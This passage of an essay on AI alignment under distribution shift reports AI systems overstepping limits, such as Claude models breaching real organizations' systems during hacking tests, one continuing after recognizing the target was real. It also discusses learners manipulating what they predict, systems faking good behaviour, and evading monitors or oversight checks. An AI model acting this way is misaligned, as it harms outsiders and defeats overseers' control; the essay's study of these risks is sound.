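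For the news service, the intended goal is to predict the interests readers already have, and the proxy is to make accurate predictions by any means. The two lead to the same behaviour only if changing the readers doesn't improve the score. Krueger and colleagues tested when a learning algorithm picks up the proxy by having it predict two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0 if the learner doesn't influence them. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, then y₁ will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes y₁ trivial to predict.

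A short calculation shows when this manipulation pays. Let σ² be the usual variance of y₁, and let y₂ have a variance of 1. If the learner always predicts 0 for both, its average squared error per step is

σ² + 1

If it always predicts 0 for y₁ and just over 0.5 for y₂, its average error settles at about

0 + 1 + 0.5² = 1.25

Manipulation therefore helps the learner in the long run whenever σ² is more than 0.25. It never helps immediately, because it adds 0.25 to the learner's error now and the benefit comes one step later.

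The standard training method adjusts a learner to reduce its current error, and learners trained this way predicted without manipulating y₁. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. A learner that happens to have made its own problem easier will score well and may get copied. With the outer loop, learners could end up manipulating y₁ at high rates, although success was still measured by prediction error.

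In a simulated news service, recommenders that went through the outer loop changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than the others. Krueger and colleagues deliberately built some drift in interests into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can increase drift, but not how much drift occurs on real sites. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own changes. This worked on the simple problem but not in the simulated news service.

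A developer could check a recommender carefully on last year's readers and still miss two problems. The recommender may change this year's readers as a side effect, even if it never learned to do so. Or a colleague may adopt a new training method that rewards such changes, while keeping the same measure of success.

### Agents that choose where to go

An agent that plans and acts has even more influence over what it meets next. Practical alignment requires that D, the deployment inputs, and M, the inputs on which the system would pursue a wrong goal, don't overlap. For a program that labels photographs, other people largely determine D. For an agent, D also depends on its policy π, as M does, so the condition becomes

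D(π) ∩ M(π) = ∅

Developers can't simply list the inputs an agent will meet and then train it to handle them, because training changes the policy, and the new policy leads to different inputs. If developers train a maze-runner to use blue doors, it will go through them into rooms where nobody has watched it.

Many agents acting together can change the situations each of them meets. The Cold Takes essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a future in which large numbers of copies of one system rapidly advance technology and transform the world, while the people who are supposed to reward good work understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Much of what each copy encountered would then result from other copies' decisions.

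### The step from safe to dangerous inputs

For a maze-runner, developers can respond to all this by trying out each new situation. In a powerful system, they can't do this for the inputs that matter most. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives a system a real option to go "rogue", for example by escaping human control or seizing power, and safe if it doesn't. To get good behaviour on dangerous inputs without trying them out first, Carlsmith proposes four steps:

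1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, with accurate checks of whether it is doing so.
2. Make sure it isn't faking, which would mean behaving well on safe inputs to mislead people about what it will do on dangerous ones.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over to new inputs, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.
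4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on those inputs.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about writing the instructions, because sabotage or escape would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable set of them. Getting good behaviour on safe inputs is harder than it sounds, because if people can't judge the work of a system that knows more than they do, they may reward bad behaviour without noticing. Some error is tolerable at this stage, though, since a system that learns to cheat on some tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world.

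Faking leaves much less room for error, and Carlsmith thinks it is probably the hardest of the four problems. Developers who train a system against a method for detecting deception may only teach it to hide its deception better. Using the method only to test the finished system is safer, but developers who keep revising their training until a system passes can cause the same problem more slowly.

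The red-door system hides nothing, so its proxy is a problem for the third step. Carlsmith illustrates this step with American football fans. Suppose an AI system always has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers train it not to press the button. The system has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins. To find out whether it will still leave the button alone when it does, the developers can keep fans of other teams, such as the Jets and the Bills, out of training and then test the system on them. If it never presses the button with those fans, and isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

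The same procedure could mislead the red-door system's developers. They could leave certain layouts, wallpapers and kinds of lighting out of training, and the system would still pass every test, because none of those changes separates doors from red things. Such tests help only if at least one of the changes resembles the future change in the respect that matters.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the move to dangerous inputs may differ from every change that developers can safely study, and he lists what may go wrong. The system may find seizing power more tempting when it is more likely to succeed, much as power corrupts people. A wider range of options may reveal that its refusal to misbehave was shallow. Greater intelligence or new information may change its understanding of the world, or its ethics, so that it applies old rules in new ways. The last category, which he says could be very large,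 is reasons that nobody has discovered yet.

Developers might try to avoid this problem by staging a fake chance to take over and watching what the system does. Carlsmith doubts that they can reliably fool a system smarter than they are. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a system that falls for the trick differs from one that sees a real opportunity. A method that works on the first kind of system still has to work on the second kind, on which nobody has tested it.

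### How unfamiliar the new situations would be

The difficulty of this step depends on how much the dangerous inputs differ from the safe ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an enormous difference. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, also from the book's online material, they allow that today's systems may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training. But they argue that a superintelligent system would meet such situations constantly, because it would have more options and could invent new ones. They compare this with the way people eat today, when almost all food is extreme by our ancestors' standards and some of it, like ice cream, exists only because people invented it.

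They also argue that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. Suppose a system divides 100 hours of work between two tasks that earn $30 and $20 an hour. If it spends x hours on the first and y hours on the second, it maximizes

30x + 20y, where x + y ≤ 100 and neither x nor y is negative.

Splitting the 100 hours evenly between the two tasks earns $2,500, but the best plan under the formula is to spend them all on the first task, which earns $3,000. If every schedule in training was fairly even, this plan is unlike any of them. If the second task was checking for safety hazards, which people value for reasons the formula leaves out, the system stops checking altogether.

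In linear problems like this one, a best solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that something similar tends to happen much more widely in practice. The argument is weaker for a system that rules out unacceptable plans and then settles for a good enough one, because it isn't searching for an extreme.

Carlsmith considers their scenario plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any. They might also keep training and overseeing it on the tasks it performs in use, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the work. In the extreme case, overseers check a random sample of the system's work, and it has a dangerous option only when nobody is checking. If the system can't tell which work they will check, the dangerous inputs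 look exactly like the ones it continues to train on.

This is a good answer to the claim that the change must be large, but the arrangement works only if training has already produced good behaviour and the overseers judge the work accurately. If they check 1% of episodes, a single harmful act has a 99% chance of going unchecked when it happens, so the checks are unlikely to stop the first serious one. Carlsmith himself points out that safe inputs become scarcer as systems become more capable. A system that is good enough at hacking may be dangerous to run on almost any network, which makes it harder to keep dangerous options away from it while it improves.

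In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recommends evaluating models on data from real, high-stakes use, but he also cautions that these data always come from the past and differ systematically from future data. A developer who retrains a system every month on the previous month's inputs is always a month behind. That delay may be acceptable for parcel deliveries, but not if one bad decision could be irreversible.

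### Exercises that were not closed

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that an assumption about its models' inputs had been false for months. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the models could look. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had breached a real organization's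 systems.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. It had noted early on that this would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later worked out that its target was real, and stopped.

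In a sealed exercise, "get the flag" and "get the flag without harming outsiders" call for the same behaviour, because there are no outsiders to harm. With an internet connection, the two goals can call for different behaviour, just as a goal about doors and a goal about red things do when a door is blue. A model that had learned only to get the flag would carry on after realizing that its target was real, as Opus 4.7 did. But a model with exactly the intended goal would also attack a real system if it believed the system was fake. The research model seems to have made this kind of mistake, since it stopped once it had corrected its belief. Mythos 5 is harder to classify, because it reached its false conclusion by explaining away good evidence, and that conclusion allowed it to continue with its task.

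In July, Anthropic favoured the explanation that the models had misunderstood their situation. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had revised this diagnosis and published an alignment assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems. Anthropic's first search had missed this incident, and finding all four took a scan of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

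noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic's admission that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, because it had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment also drew on resampled transcripts and on the models' activations. One of the problems it identified was recklessness, a propensity to keep working on the assigned task even when doing so could cause harm. In a sealed exercise, recklessness of this kind would do no harm to outsiders, so nobody would have had a reason to train it away there.

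The incidents don't clearly show either a diverging proxy or a mistaken belief. Opus 4.7 provides the best evidence for a diverging proxy and the research model the best evidence for a mistaken belief, but Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

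### Stating the range, noticing its edge, and stopping

A developer could claim only that a system behaves as intended within a stated range, and that it will stop or ask for help outside that range. This is a more modest claim than saying the system is aligned, but each part relies on further assumptions.

Stating a range of situations assumes that people can describe it in terms they can check, that they do check it, and that the description stays true until the next check. In Anthropic's exercises, the prompt stated a range by specifying that there was no internet access, but this was false and neither company knew it. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

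The statement also has to cover more than the system's surroundings. For the red-door system, it might name the buildings, the version of the network, the equipment fitted to the machine and the date of the next inspection, and it might ban red folders. Fitting a new arm to the machine would then void the claim, even if the paint on the doors hadn't changed.

Detecting inputs outside the range works only if the detector responds to the differences that matter. A detector that compares camera images with the training images might flag new wallpaper and miss a small red folder. One built from the features the maze-runner has learned may not register a blue door. A separate detector needn't have this limitation, but users who look for ways to fool the system can also look for ways to fool the detector.

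Even a good detector of inputs outside the range will raise mostly false alarms if those inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is outside the range, and the detector flags 99% of those inputs and 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million inputs, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. At two minutes each, the alarms will take about 337 hours to review, and the reviewer may soon start approving the flagged inputs without looking.

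A system can also notice that something is wrong and carry on, as Opus 4.7 did. An external monitor set to halt the exercise if any traffic reached the internet would not have depended on how the model interpreted its situation.

Stopping or asking works only if stopping is safe, there is time to do it, and someone competent will answer. A maze-runner can safely stop in most corridors, though not in front of a fire exit. A system halfway through moving a company's records might do more damage by stopping than by finishing. The research model stopped on its own, but only after it had broken into a company. To prevent such a break-in, a system would have to stop as soon as it suspected something was wrong, which would mean more false alarms.

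If a system learns in training to stop and ask, its designers also have to hope that it will do so on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones they need it for. A maze-runner might learn to stop for the oddities its trainers showed it, such as flickering lights, and still drive past a blue door. This is the same problem as Carlsmith's third step, though perhaps easier, because the system only has to recognize that something is unfamiliar, not work out what to do about it.

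Instead of relying on a learned habit, designers can use a simple fixed device, such as a switch that cuts the motor when the machine leaves the inspected area. That would work well for a maze-runner. But the invoice assistant that wants the company's money would have a reason to look for a way around any such device, and to say nothing when it noticed that the checks on payments had lapsed.
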